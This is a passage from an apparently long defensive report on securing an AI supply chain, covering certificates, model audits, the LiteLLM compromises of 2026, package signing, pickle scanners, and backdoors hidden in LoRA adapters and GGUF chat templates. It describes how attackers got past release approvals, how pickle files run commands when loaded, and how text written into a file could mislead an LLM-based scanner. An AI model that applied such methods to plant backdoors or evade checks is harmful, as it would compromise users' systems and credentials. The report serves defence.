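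A simple count of breaches can mislead buyers about whether certification reduces them. Large companies are more likely to hold certificates and are also more attractive to attackers. Certified companies may also detect and disclose more of their breaches. A fair test would compare suppliers of similar size and business, and use only certificates issued before the breaches. Commercial vendor ratings, which are based partly on what outsiders can see, such as servers with outdated software, need the same kind of test. A buyer who wants to set a minimum score should first ask the rating company for such a comparison. Even a rating that predicted ordinary breaches well could be a poor guide to backdoors in model weights, since the victims may never discover them.

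### The Delve allegations and LiteLLM

All this assumes that the audit took place as described. Delve sells software that helps companies prepare for SOC 2 and ISO 27001 audits. In March 2026 an anonymous writer, deepdelver, alleged in *Delve* (2026) that the company produced false evidence and drafted auditors' conclusions for audit firms that approved them without proper review. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), companies that relied on the certificates might be liable if the certificates were flawed.

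One of Delve's customers was LiteLLM, which makes software that forwards requests to many model providers, much like the router in the running example. Later that month, attackers released versions of LiteLLM's open-source package that contained credential-stealing malware. TechInformed reported that LiteLLM's website had advertised SOC 2 Type 2 and ISO 27001 certification. LiteLLM had hired Delve twice to obtain its certifications, according to Digital Today, which relayed a TechCrunch report.

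Delve denied the accusations on 20 March, saying that it does not conduct audits or issue fake reports, that independent licensed auditors issue the final reports, and that customers can choose their own auditor. Four days later it offered customers free re-audits and penetration tests. In *LiteLLM + Vanta*, Dholakia announced that LiteLLM would seek both certifications again through Vanta, another compliance company, and was looking for independent auditors to check its practices. The post did not name Delve. LiteLLM has since announced in *Our Updated SOC 2 Type 2 Report Is Available* that customers can obtain a new report.

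The customer relationship and the recertification are well documented, but the central accusation comes from an anonymous source and Delve disputes it. The published accounts also do not show that LiteLLM's earlier reports were false, or that better ones would have prevented the attack. An honest auditor might have asked how LiteLLM protected the accounts it uses to publish software, but would not normally inspect each release for malware.

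The allegations give buyers a reason to check the auditor as well as the supplier. A buyer can confirm that the auditor holds a licence, ask the auditor directly whether the report is genuine, and find out who selected the auditor. The buyer can also check whether the report describes specific tests, since a report that would fit any software company is little evidence that anyone examined the supplier.

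### Auditing a model through queries or weights

A model audit may consist entirely of prompts and replies. This can give useful information about common failures. Suppose an auditor draws n prompts at random from ordinary use and the model behaves well on all of them. With 95% confidence, the share of ordinary prompts that would make it misbehave is then below about

3 ÷ n

With 10,000 prompts, that is 3 in 10,000. The calculation works for accidental faults, since the prompts that cause them turn up in ordinary use at a steady rate, but it does not work for a secret trigger, which ordinary prompts may never contain.

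An auditor who has a model's weights can examine its internal activity, which is how Gu and colleagues saw which neurons responded to the sticker on a stop sign. The auditor can also calculate how a small change to a prompt would affect the output, and use the result to guide a search for triggers. Training records can add evidence that the model's replies and weights don't provide, such as where the data came from and who changed it.

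Suppliers have good reasons to resist sharing model weights and training records. The weights may have cost a great deal to produce, and anyone with a leaked copy can run the model without paying and study it for ways around its safeguards. The supplier cannot recall that copy. Training records may contain trade secrets or personal data.

Secure access is a possible compromise. The auditor works at the supplier's premises, or on a computer from which the weights cannot be removed, and takes away only results that both sides have agreed to release. A confidentiality agreement covers whatever the auditor learns. The AI Act Service Desk's amended text contains a similar compromise for when one company turns another's product into a high-risk system. The original provider must usually supply documentation, disclose known failure modes and give "targeted technical access, including for testing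 and validation", but its trade secrets remain protected. Providers are exempt if they have clearly specified that their system is not to become high-risk.

Secure access leaves the supplier in control of the test environment, so a dishonest supplier could show the auditor a clean model and serve customers a different one. To reduce this risk, the auditor should record a hash of the weights and ask for evidence that the service runs the same file. A small buyer may not be able to demand any of this, but several customers could pay for one audit and share the results.

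### Excluding a supplier without testing its product

A buyer who cannot test a product well enough can refuse to deal with its maker. Governments have done this with DeepSeek, a Chinese company that offers a chatbot and downloadable models. In January 2025, Italy's data protection authority blocked the chatbot after receiving what it considered inadequate answers about personal data. The following month, Australia ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, citing the amount of data the company collected and the risk that a foreign government would demand it.

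Neither justification depends on evidence of tampering. Supporters of such bans can reply that testing today's product cannot show what a government might order its maker to do next year. That argument is strongest for a chatbot or an API, where the supplier receives every request and can change the service at any time. It is weaker for a model downloaded to the buyer's own servers, because the model does not by itself send data to its developer. Such a model could still contain a backdoor, as could a model from any other country. A ban by brand can also miss models that other companies have adapted from DeepSeek's, unless the buyer's AIBOM traces each model's ancestry.

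The US Defense Department had vetted Anthropic, an American supplier, before designating it a supply-chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Department had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after an 18-month investigation and had identified no supply-chain risk from the company before March 2026. Anthropic's terms prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, but the Department demanded permission for all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February 2026, and Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under both FASCSA and section 3252.

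Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the Department's reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation, and that the model could contain "hidden biases or backdoors". He also objected to the company's conduct in the negotiations and in the press, and to its questioning of the military's use of Claude in one operation. Anthropic has suggested that this last complaint was based on a misunderstanding.

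Judge Rita Lin rejected the section 3252 designation on 27 August. The government's record described no technical means by which Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that the company could not access, alter or shut down Claude on the Department's systems, and that changing the model meant training a replacement. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She also noted that on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael was still negotiating and told Anthropic the two sides were "very close".

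The appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under FASCSA on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes both opinions at length. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under the law without a bad motive. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Department could not be expected to use old versions forever. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law concerns subversive and deceptive acts and that Congress did not mean it to cover a contractor who openly enforces restrictions.

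Neither court found that Anthropic had hidden a function in Claude. The appeals court attributed the designation to Anthropic's refusal in an April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Under Thomas and Francillon's definition, a restriction written into the contract is not a backdoor, because the user knows about it.

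The government's case rests on what a supplier might do later. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reported that the government's lawyer told the appeals court there was a "very real prospect of new red lines". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defended the designation for a similar reason, arguing that a military that depends on a product cannot plan properly if the vendor reserves control over lawful uses. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that distrusts a supplier can stop buying from it without declaring it a threat to national security. CCIA, which supported Anthropic in court, fears that the ruling will let officials use the designation to extract concessions from other contractors.

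Lin's ruling does not fully address one technical argument for the Department's caution. She faulted the record for not explaining why tests before deployment would be insufficient to find hidden biases. By her account, evaluators test each new Claude model with prompts that resemble real tasks and compare the replies with baselines. Such tests can miss a secret trigger, so trust in the developer does matter, but they could miss one in a competitor's model too. The government conceded that the technology gave it no reason to single out Anthropic, so its remaining reason was its view of the company.

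The FASCSA exclusion stands for now, but on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) judged from three earlier cases that the court would probably grant it, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

Removing a banned supplier can take much longer than announcing the ban. In early March the Department gave its offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and extended the ban to its contractors. Trade associations told Lin's court that their members had no clear guidance on work that Anthropic's models had helped to produce. If the coding assistant's owner were a defence contractor, it would have to find out whether the router ever sent requests to Claude, and perhaps which code Claude had written. An AIBOM that listed only "three providers, names as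 advertised" would be little help in checking whether Claude was used and no help in identifying the code it wrote.

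## Verifying where software and models come from

Contracts, certificates and audits are evidence about a supplier, but a buyer can also check the software package or model file itself. The owner of the coding assistant can find out whether a file has changed since its engineers last tested it, who approved it, and sometimes which source code it came from. In 2026 attackers twice compromised LiteLLM, the library for calling AI models that appeared among Delve's customers, and the two attacks together tested almost every check of this kind.

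### Hashes, signatures, attestations and rebuilds

Suppose the company installs version 4.2.0 of the Python library that loads its model. To pin the hash, its engineers compute the hash of the package file and write it into a lock file, a list of the exact packages an application needs. Whenever a server installs the library again, the installer computes the hash of the file it has just downloaded and stops if the two differ. Most tools use a method called SHA-256, which produces a number 256 bits long. To make a different file with the same hash as an existing one, an attacker would have to try about

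2²⁵⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁷⁷

files, which no computer can do. A match therefore proves that the company has the same file as before. Like the hashes in the company's AIBOM, it does not prove that the first file was safe.

A version number alone is a weaker pin. The Python repository PyPI stops publishers from overwriting a file but lets them delete a release and upload another under the same version number (Hopper, 2026, *PyPI Moved 1.92 Exabytes Last Year. Its Safety Team Is One Person*). An attacker with a stolen account could do the same. Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run, have a similar weakness. Users often request an image by a tag such as "latest", and the publisher can move that tag to a different image at any time. Requesting the image by its hash avoids this.

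To sign a file, the publisher's software computes the file's hash and combines it with a private key, a secret number, to produce a signature. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key approved exactly this file. The buyer needs a genuine copy of the publisher's public key, because an attacker who can replace that copy can sign files with a key of their own. Even with the right key, a valid signature doesn't show that a file is harmless, and someone who steals an honest publisher's private key can use it to sign malware.

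A build attestation also shows the buyer how the file was built. Most projects use an automated service to turn source code into a package that people can install. The service records the hash of the finished file, the repository that holds the source code, the commit (the saved version of that code) and the workflow (the instructions the service followed), then signs the record. The buyer checks the signature, compares the hash with that of the downloaded file, and compares the repository and workflow with the ones the project normally uses. These checks expose a package that someone built on a laptop and uploaded with a stolen password. But an attacker who changes the source code or the workflow can still produce a malicious package with an accurate attestation.

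A reproducible build lets buyers check which source code a package came from without trusting the build service. The developers remove everything that varies between builds, such as timestamps and file order, so that anyone who builds the same source code with the same tools gets an identical file. If several people independently rebuild the package and all get a file with the published hash, the package came from that source code, unless the tools they share are compromised. Someone still has to read the source code to find out whether it is malicious.

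This last check is rarely possible for models. Publishers seldom release all their training data, and repeating the training could cost millions. Even with the data and the money, a second run would probably produce different weights, because AI chips often add numbers in a varying order, and the tiny rounding differences grow during training. For its downloaded model, the company can usually check only hashes and, if the publisher provides them, signatures.

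### Signing without a stored key

Keeping a private key secret for years is difficult, and that long discouraged open-source developers from signing their work. Sigstore, a free service under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), lets them sign without storing a key. A developer or an automated workflow proves its identity through an existing account, such as a GitHub account. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that links this identity to a new key. The signing software uses the key once and discards it, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log that nobody can edit undetected. The buyer checks that the signature came from the expected identity, such as a particular project's release workflow. Publishers can watch the log for signatures under their identity that they did not make.

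PyPI applies the same idea to uploads. Traditionally, a project's release workflow holds an API token, a kind of password that anyone who copies it can use until the project revokes it. PyPI's alternative, Trusted Publishing, has the project register the workflow allowed to publish. At each release, GitHub confirms the workflow's identity and PyPI gives it a short-lived token. PyPI (2024) added attestations that link each file to the repository, workflow and commit that produced it. Sigstore explained at the time that projects using Trusted Publishing with the standard GitHub tool create these attestations automatically.

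Adoption has grown quickly from a low base. By Sigstore's count, just over 5% of the 360 most popular projects were publishing attestations soon after the launch in late 2024. A year later, PyPI (2025) reported that more than 50,000 projects used Trusted Publishing, which accounted for more than 20% of the year's uploads. It also reported that 17% of uploads included an attestation, which means more than 3 million of the year's 3.9 million new files had none. These figures measure what publishers provide, and buyers may check attestations far less often. Repositories for other programming languages, including npm, crates.io and RubyGems, have also adopted the approach, according to the abstract of EuroPython's July talk *Should you trust Trusted Publishing?* (2026).

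The company can record which of its packages normally have an attestation, and investigate any new release that arrives without one. It can't reject every package that lacks an attestation, because that would exclude about five files in six.

In 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, an image-recognition package, and used it to install cryptocurrency miners on users' computers. According to the Python Developer Tooling Handbook, they got in by injecting commands into the project's GitHub workflow. The first malicious releases had valid attestations because the project's real workflow had published them. The attestations did not stop anyone from installing the malware, but investigators used them to identify which workflow and commit to examine. Later malicious releases had no attestations, which suggested that the attackers had used a stolen API token. The token still worked even though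 the project had moved to Trusted Publishing.

An attestation is only as reliable as the system that produces it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), another OpenSSF project, grades this reliability. At Build Level 1, the publisher provides a record of the build, which it could easily get wrong or falsify. At Level 2, a hosted service generates and signs the record, so a developer cannot make one up on their own computer. Level 3 requires the service to isolate builds from one another and prevent the project's build instructions from accessing the signing key. A company could ask for Level 3 in a contract, but the build levels do not cover the safety of the source code. SLSA has a separate Source track for how a project controls changes to its code, and the highest level of that track requires a second person to review each change.

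OpenSSF also publishes a tool for signing models, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025. A model usually consists of many files, including several for the weights, one for the vocabulary and others for settings. The tool computes a hash for each file, lists the hashes in a manifest and signs the manifest, either with an ordinary key or through Sigstore. The check fails if someone later replaces even a single settings file. Nvidia signs the models in its own catalogue this way, but model signing is much less established than package signing, and model hubs offer no adoption figures comparable to PyPI's. If the publisher of the coding assistant's model does not sign it, the company can at least request an exact revision and record a hash for every file, so that it can confirm the model it runs is the one it tested.

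### March 2026: stolen publishing credentials

Attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 of LiteLLM to PyPI at 10:39 UTC on 24 March 2026, and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. Both versions stole passwords, cloud credentials and API keys. The malware in 1.82.7 ran only if a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the part that works as a router. Version 1.82.8 included a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so installing the package was enough.

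The attackers had obtained LiteLLM's publishing credentials through Trivy, a security scanner they had compromised several days earlier. According to Boost Security's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, they redirected 75 of the 76 version tags on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026) identifies three weaknesses at LiteLLM: it ran its tests, scans and releases in one environment, kept long-lived publishing credentials there, and had not pinned the version of Trivy. The compromised scanner could therefore read the password to LiteLLM's PyPI account.

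It is not certain exactly how the token leaked. Boost Security inspected logs from LiteLLM's scanning job for 19 to 24 March, and every run it sampled had installed a clean version of Trivy. It thinks a developer or another job may have downloaded the malicious version from elsewhere. PyPI's advisory, OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2* (2026), also attributes the exposed token to Trivy but doesn't specify how it leaked.

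Comparing the uploads with the source code would have exposed the tampering. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) reported that LiteLLM's GitHub repository had no release or tag matching 1.82.8. But LiteLLM did not yet use Trusted Publishing, so a missing attestation would not have helped a buyer tell the malicious uploads from genuine releases. FutureSearch, an AI research company, found the malware by luck, when a bug made it launch endless copies of itself and crash an engineer's computer.

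Anyone who checked the project's own page for news might have been misled. A researcher posted a public warning there at 11:48. An hour later, the attackers closed it using the GitHub account of Krrish Dholakia, LiteLLM's chief executive. Boost Security counted 334 comments on the warning. 293 of them were generic messages of thanks, mostly posted from accounts apparently stolen from real developers.

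### How long the March versions were available

Published figures for how long the backdoored LiteLLM releases were available on PyPI range from 40 minutes to three hours. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes. FutureSearch's follow-up, *LiteLLM Hack*, puts PyPI's quarantine at 11:25, which would be 46 minutes after the first upload. Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* (2026) gives about three hours.

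The best figure for the time from upload to quarantine is 2 hours 32 minutes, from PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), because PyPI imposed the quarantine and has the records. PyPI received its first report 1 hour 19 minutes after the upload, so on the two shorter accounts it would have quarantined LiteLLM before anyone reported a problem. The public warning at 11:48 also fits PyPI's timeline better than a quarantine at 11:25. PyPI does not say which of the two uploads it counted from, so the quarantine began at about 13:11 or 13:24. LiteLLM tells users to check anything they installed up to 16:00, by which time PyPI had deleted both versions. Searching up to then is safer than stopping at the quarantine.

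The download figures conflict for the same reason. FutureSearch found 46,996 downloads of the malicious versions, but it counted only the first 46 minutes. PyPI counted more than 119,000 over the whole period, or about 780 a minute. LiteLLM's normal rate is about 1,700 installations a minute, so the malicious versions' share was roughly

780 ÷ 1,700 ≈ 46%

PyPI concludes that 40% to 50% of installations had no pinned version and took the newest one. There were fewer victims than downloads, since automated systems often download the same package many times.

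Some of those users had installed LiteLLM only as a dependency of another package. FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on it directly, and 2,054 of them (88%) would have accepted a malicious version. Of the other 283, 209 required one exact version and 74 set an upper limit that happened to exclude the new releases. A limit such as "below 2.0" still allowed the malicious version 1.82.8. FutureSearch also points out that a lock file protects only the application it belongs to. If a library's developers use one for their own tests but publish the library with a loose requirement, people who install the library still get the newest LiteLLM.

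### What LiteLLM changed after March

LiteLLM paused its releases and hired the security company Mandiant to investigate. With a second company, Veria Labs, it also checked its previous 20 versions for signs of the malware, and it compared each package with the matching source code and published the hashes. On 30 March it released version 1.83.0 from a new pipeline. The main changes were these:

- Tests, security scans and releases now ran in isolated environments, and the release code had its own repository.
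- Trusted Publishing replaced the long-lived PyPI credentials.
- LiteLLM signed its Docker images with Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool, using a stored key.
- It fixed Docker release tags in place, so that nobody could move a version number to another image.
- It pinned the GitHub add-ons in its pipeline, and planned to wait before upgrading other packages.
- It deleted about 6,000 old branches of its code, which an attacker might have used to run workflows.

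LiteLLM also planned to add SLSA build provenance. Normally, an authorised engineer had to start each release, and an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office had to approve it.

These changes addressed the weaknesses the March attackers had exploited. FutureSearch argued that Trusted Publishing would have prevented that attack, because the attackers would have needed to compromise a GitHub workflow, not just a PyPI token. That is probably true of the initial upload, but within about two hours the attackers controlled Dholakia's GitHub account, which they used to make 70 private repositories public. With that access, they might have been able to change the workflow too.

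### October 2026: a malicious release from the official pipeline

An attacker did this in October. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is LiteLLM's final account of the attack and corrects some of the company's updates from that day.

On 27 May 2026, someone at LiteLLM committed a configuration file to a public repository. The file contained the master key to an experimental system in which AI agents proposed changes to LiteLLM's code. Staff noticed quickly, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but nobody revoked the master key. Overwriting the commit did not secure the key, because anyone could have copied the file first.

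The attacker used the key on 10 October, 136 days after the mistake. The agent system needed access to GitHub to propose changes, and LiteLLM had given it a token from the account that owned the company's GitHub organisation. An account with narrow permissions would have been enough. The attacker extracted the token and gained an owner's control over every repository. Two-factor authentication did not prevent this, because GitHub issues this type of token after the user has passed that check.

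The attacker used the owner's token to add workflows to internal repositories. These workflows collected any credentials available there, including the tokens of two engineers who were allowed to maintain the code. The attacker then tried to make the release repository build LiteLLM from a malicious copy of the code, but could not get the change approved. So the attacker used the owner's token to switch off the repository's restrictions and made the change.

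The release still needed approval. That week LiteLLM had relaxed its rule about the device in the office to publish fixes more often, and any two engineers could now start and approve a release. On 21 October the attacker started a release with one stolen token and approved it with another. LiteLLM's own pipeline built, signed and published the malicious version 1.107.0. Jensen and Wang note that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax the rule, and think the attacker used separate identities to look less suspicious in the logs.

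*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) reports two malicious components in the package, both of which ran every time Python started. *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the malware also took the model providers' keys from the proxy's database. If a company uses LiteLLM as its router, those keys give access to every model account the router uses.

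*LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, reports that the package was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC (1 hour 44 minutes) and the Docker images were available from 11:46 to 14:20 (2 hours 34 minutes). The images stayed up that long partly because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the Docker registry. Users were exposed if they requested version 1.107.0 or one of the movable tags "latest", "main-latest" and "main-stable". LiteLLM's March change had locked only the tags for numbered releases. Customers on its separate enterprise release were unaffected.

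LiteLLM locked its public registries, removed all but one account from its GitHub organisation, and began revoking all its tokens. It replaced its image-signing key on 23 October. According to LiteLLM, releases since version 1.111.0-dev.3 use Sigstore without a stored key, a change it announced on 15 November. This leaves no signing key to steal, but the October attacker had not needed one. In release notes from 4 December, copied in Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), LiteLLM tells users to check that an image's certificate names the release workflow in its "project-releaser" repository. The attacker altered that repository, so the same check would probably have passed on 21 October.

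A stricter check might have caught the change. A PyPI attestation identifies the commit as well as the workflow, so a buyer can hold back any release whose workflow has changed since the previous version and have someone review the difference. This takes staff time, and most workflow changes are harmless, but it would make sense for the few packages that handle the company's most valuable credentials, such as a router library.

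### Which controls would have stopped each attack

| Control | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with hashes, made before the attack | Yes | Yes |
| Docker image requested by its hash | Not needed, as the official images were clean | Yes |
| Checking the publisher's signature | No, LiteLLM did not yet sign its releases | No, the pipeline signed the malicious release |
| Requiring an attestation from the usual workflow | Yes, if LiteLLM had already been issuing them | Probably not, as the usual workflow published the release |
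| Comparing the package with LiteLLM's public source code | Yes, no matching release existed | Probably, as the package came from another repository |
| Trusted Publishing | Probably, if LiteLLM had also revoked its old tokens | No, LiteLLM already used it |
| Revoking exposed credentials promptly | Only if LiteLLM had discovered the theft in time | Yes, if it had revoked the master key before 10 October |
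| Release approval from a device in the office | No, the attackers bypassed the pipeline | Not for long, as the owner's token could remove the rule |
| Three-day wait before installing new releases | Yes | Yes on PyPI; Docker users would have needed a similar rule |

Buyers could have protected themselves from both attacks by checking a hash or waiting before installing a new release. Neither measure depends on accounts at LiteLLM, whereas the owner's token could override nearly all the controls LiteLLM had added after March. In October, the release repository's approval rule still blocked the attacker's first attempt to change the repository. The attacker then had to switch off protections, which was more likely to attract attention, but LiteLLM discovered the attack only after the release.

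A lock file protects the company only until an engineer updates it. An update at noon on 21 October would have recorded the hash of version 1.107.0, and every later check would then have passed. The waiting period guards against such an update, so the two controls work best together.

### The cost of waiting

The security engineers at PyPI recommend setting the installer to ignore any release less than three days old. Both main Python installers now support this. Three days would have been long enough for LiteLLM and for Telnyx, another package that the same campaign hit in March. PyPI quarantined Telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes. In 2025 PyPI dealt with 66% of malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, and the slowest took four days.

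Those times are counted from the first report, so the wait helps only if someone notices the malware early. The wait would not have stopped the XZ Utils backdoor, which went unnoticed in released versions for about five weeks. An attacker who expects a three-day wait can also write malware that stays inactive for a week.

If everyone waited, there would also be fewer early users to discover an attack. PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM in March from people who had encountered the malicious versions or heard about them. Security companies reduce this problem by examining new releases without waiting. Socket's *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026) appeared on 21 October, about two hours after the malicious upload. Waiting works as long as these companies keep looking and attackers do not get past their scanners.

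The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays security fixes. In their August 2026 update, Dholakia and Jaffer reported 79 security fixes in a month. At that rate, a company that always waits three days is missing about eight published fixes at any time. Most of them may not matter to that company, but Jensen, Dholakia and Jaffer (2026) warn in *Introducing the LiteLLM Private Registry* that attackers can use AI agents to help them work out the flaw from a public patch before users have upgraded.

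LiteLLM gives organisations that use its private registry the fixes for the most severe flaws before it publishes them. Those organisations can then test an update before the public fix reveals the flaw to attackers. Everyone else unknowingly runs the flawed version in the meantime, and an attacker who gains access to the registry can learn about the flaws early from the fixes.

LiteLLM users faced both risks within a week in October. On the 15th, Woollacott (2026), in *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft*, reported advice to patch LiteLLM immediately. Six days later, a user who followed that advice by installing the newest version at the wrong moment would have installed malware. According to Tetrate's *Is LiteLLM Safe to Use?* (2026), the flaws affected only versions before 1.83.9, and LiteLLM had reached version 1.99 by August. Even a user who routinely waited three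 days before installing new releases would have had the fix for months, so the flaws endangered only those who had stopped upgrading.

Caution after an attack can easily delay fixes. After its experience in March, FutureSearch (2026) began staying a release or two behind. It later deployed a version with a billing fault that LiteLLM had fixed three weeks earlier. A security flaw could have gone unpatched in the same way.

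The coding assistant's owner could wait three days by default before installing a new release and allow exceptions for security fixes. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, already skip the waiting period for these fixes. But an attacker in control of a project could describe a malicious release as an urgent fix, so an engineer should approve each exception. The engineer should first look for a version that contains the fix and is already more than three days old, as many were in October. If there is none, the decision depends on who can reach the flaw. A flaw that lets strangers take over a router on the open internet may justify installing the new release within hours, after comparing it with the source code and running it on a test machine that holds no real credentials. If only a few employees can reach the vulnerable part, the company can usually wait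 the three days.

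## Inspecting model files and agent add-ons

A matching hash shows the coding assistant's owner that the file is the one the publisher released, but not what it will do when a program opens it. Some formats store only numbers, while others allow code to run as the file loads.

### How opening a pickle file can run code

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and developers have long used it for models. A pickle file is a sequence of instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Most do routine work, such as creating a number or adding an item to a list, but one kind imports a Python function by name, and another calls that function with values from the file. Developers rely on these two kinds to rebuild complicated models. An attacker can use them to import the function that runs operating-system commands and call it with any command they choose.

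The command runs with the same permissions as the program that loads the model. On the coding assistant's server, it could copy the company's router keys, and the model might still load and answer questions as usual.

The safetensors format, which Hugging Face released in 2022, has no such instructions. A safetensors file begins with a list of the name, shape, number format and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The loading program copies the weights into memory and never calls a function named in the file. To run code when the file loads, an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program. The format doesn't prevent or remove behaviour trained into the weights, which is the same in any format.

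If a model comes only as a pickle file, a restricted loader is the next best choice. PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, has one that permits only a short list of functions. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 84 malicious and 252 harmless models. It blocked every malicious model but also refused 95 of the harmless ones (38%). PyTorch now uses this loader by default, but some libraries switch it off so their own models will load. The paper's alternative, also called PickleBall, uses the source code of the library that made a model to determine which functions the model needs. It also blocked all 84 malicious models and refused 51 harmless ones. An attacker might still do harm by combining permitted functions, though the researchers knew of no such attack.

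### How common unsafe and malicious files are

Two studies counted pickle files in popular Hugging Face repositories. In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues found them in 44.9% of repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads, judging by file extensions. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered only popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, and tested whether files the hub had not scanned really used pickle. It found pickle in 929 of 10,023 repositories, or 9.3%. The earlier count included years of older models, so the difference does not measure a decline, but the lower figure suggests that most publishers of popular new models now use other formats.

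Users still downloaded repositories containing pickle files 2.1 billion times in March 2025. About 1.7 billion of those downloads were of repositories that also offered safetensors, and the figures do not show which version each user loaded. Kellas and colleagues also found adapted versions of recent language models that came with an extra pickle file recording the training settings, so a repository with safe weights can still contain an unsafe file.

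Known malicious models are rare. *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites one scan that found 91 malicious models among about 760,000 and another that found 14 among 12,793, a rate about nine times higher. Each team used its own detector on its own selection of models, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for the whole hub. The hub hosted 2.7 million models in April 2026, according to *PickleFuzzer* (2026).

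### False alarms and misses

When malicious files are this rare, most alarms are false. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand the 21 pickle files in their survey that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and judged them all harmless. Most were versions of YOLO, an image-recognition model, which use a general-purpose Python function to rebuild part of the network. Attackers can use the same function, so a scanner that checks only the function's name cannot tell harmless files from malicious ones.

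Qin and colleagues then compared four scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models.

| Scanner | Files it could read | False alarms among harmless files read | Misses among malicious files read |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The last two columns leave out files that a scanner could not read, which makes some of the tools look better than they are. ModelScan missed seven of the malicious files it read and could not read about nine others, so it raised no alarm for roughly one malicious file in six. A buyer should treat "could not scan" as a failed check.

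PickleScan, which Hugging Face uses, caught every malicious file it could read, but checking its alarms would take a lot of work. Suppose a company scans 10,000 pickle files and malicious ones are as common as in the scan that found 14 among 12,793. About 11 files would be malicious, and at PickleScan's false-alarm rate, about 2,900 harmless files would also be flagged, so one alarm in 260 would be real. At DITTO's false-alarm rate, about one in seven would be real. The actual proportions may be higher, because the test included many files that Hugging Face had failed to scan, and these may be unusual.

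DITTO does better because it records how a file would use each suspicious function, without running the file, and then asks a language model whether that use makes sense for loading a model. The results depend heavily on which language model it uses. When Qin and colleagues switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, though most of these were demonstrations that did no real damage. An attacker could also write text into the file to mislead the language model. The researchers tried this once and it failed, but an attacker could try many times.

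Attackers can evade scanners in two general ways. They can package a file so that the scanner and the loading program read different contents, or they can reach a dangerous function by a route the scanner does not follow. Buyers can avoid both problems by refusing pickle files altogether, since most publishers of new models offer other formats.

### Custom loading code and adapters

Some models have an architecture that standard libraries do not support, so their publishers put Python files in the repository, and the user's library downloads and runs these to build the model. Hugging Face's Transformers library does this only if the user turns on the "trust_remote_code" setting. Safetensors does not protect against malicious code in these files, because they are separate from the file it secures. If the company needs the code, an engineer should read it and pin the exact revision, as with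 a software package.

An adapter is a small file of extra weights that changes how a larger model behaves. In the most common type, LoRA, the original table of weights W stays fixed and the adapter supplies two much smaller tables, B and A:

W′ = W + BA

For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, an adapter of rank 16 contains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. Adapters therefore take little computing power to train and are easy to share. An attacker can train a backdoor into one without changing the original model file, so that file's hash will still match. An adapter may also come as a pickle file, which can run code when it is loaded. The company should inspect the adapter like any other model file, then test it together with the model, because tests of the original model alone cannot show how the combination behaves.

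### Backdoors in chat templates

A chat model takes each conversation in a particular layout, with markers that show who wrote each message. The chat template is a small program that produces this layout every time someone sends a message. GGUF, a popular format for compressed models, stores the template in the same file as the weights. Hugging Face hosted about 1.8 million GGUF files in April 2026.

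In February 2026, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues showed in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* that an attacker can hide a backdoor in a model's chat template. The attacker downloads a genuine GGUF file, adds fewer than ten lines to its template and publishes the altered copy. This requires no access to the training data or the victim's computers, and it leaves the weights unchanged. The victim has to choose the altered copy, which is a realistic mistake because developers often release only full-size weights, so many users get compressed versions from volunteers.

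If T is the original template and m is the conversation, the altered template T′ works like this:

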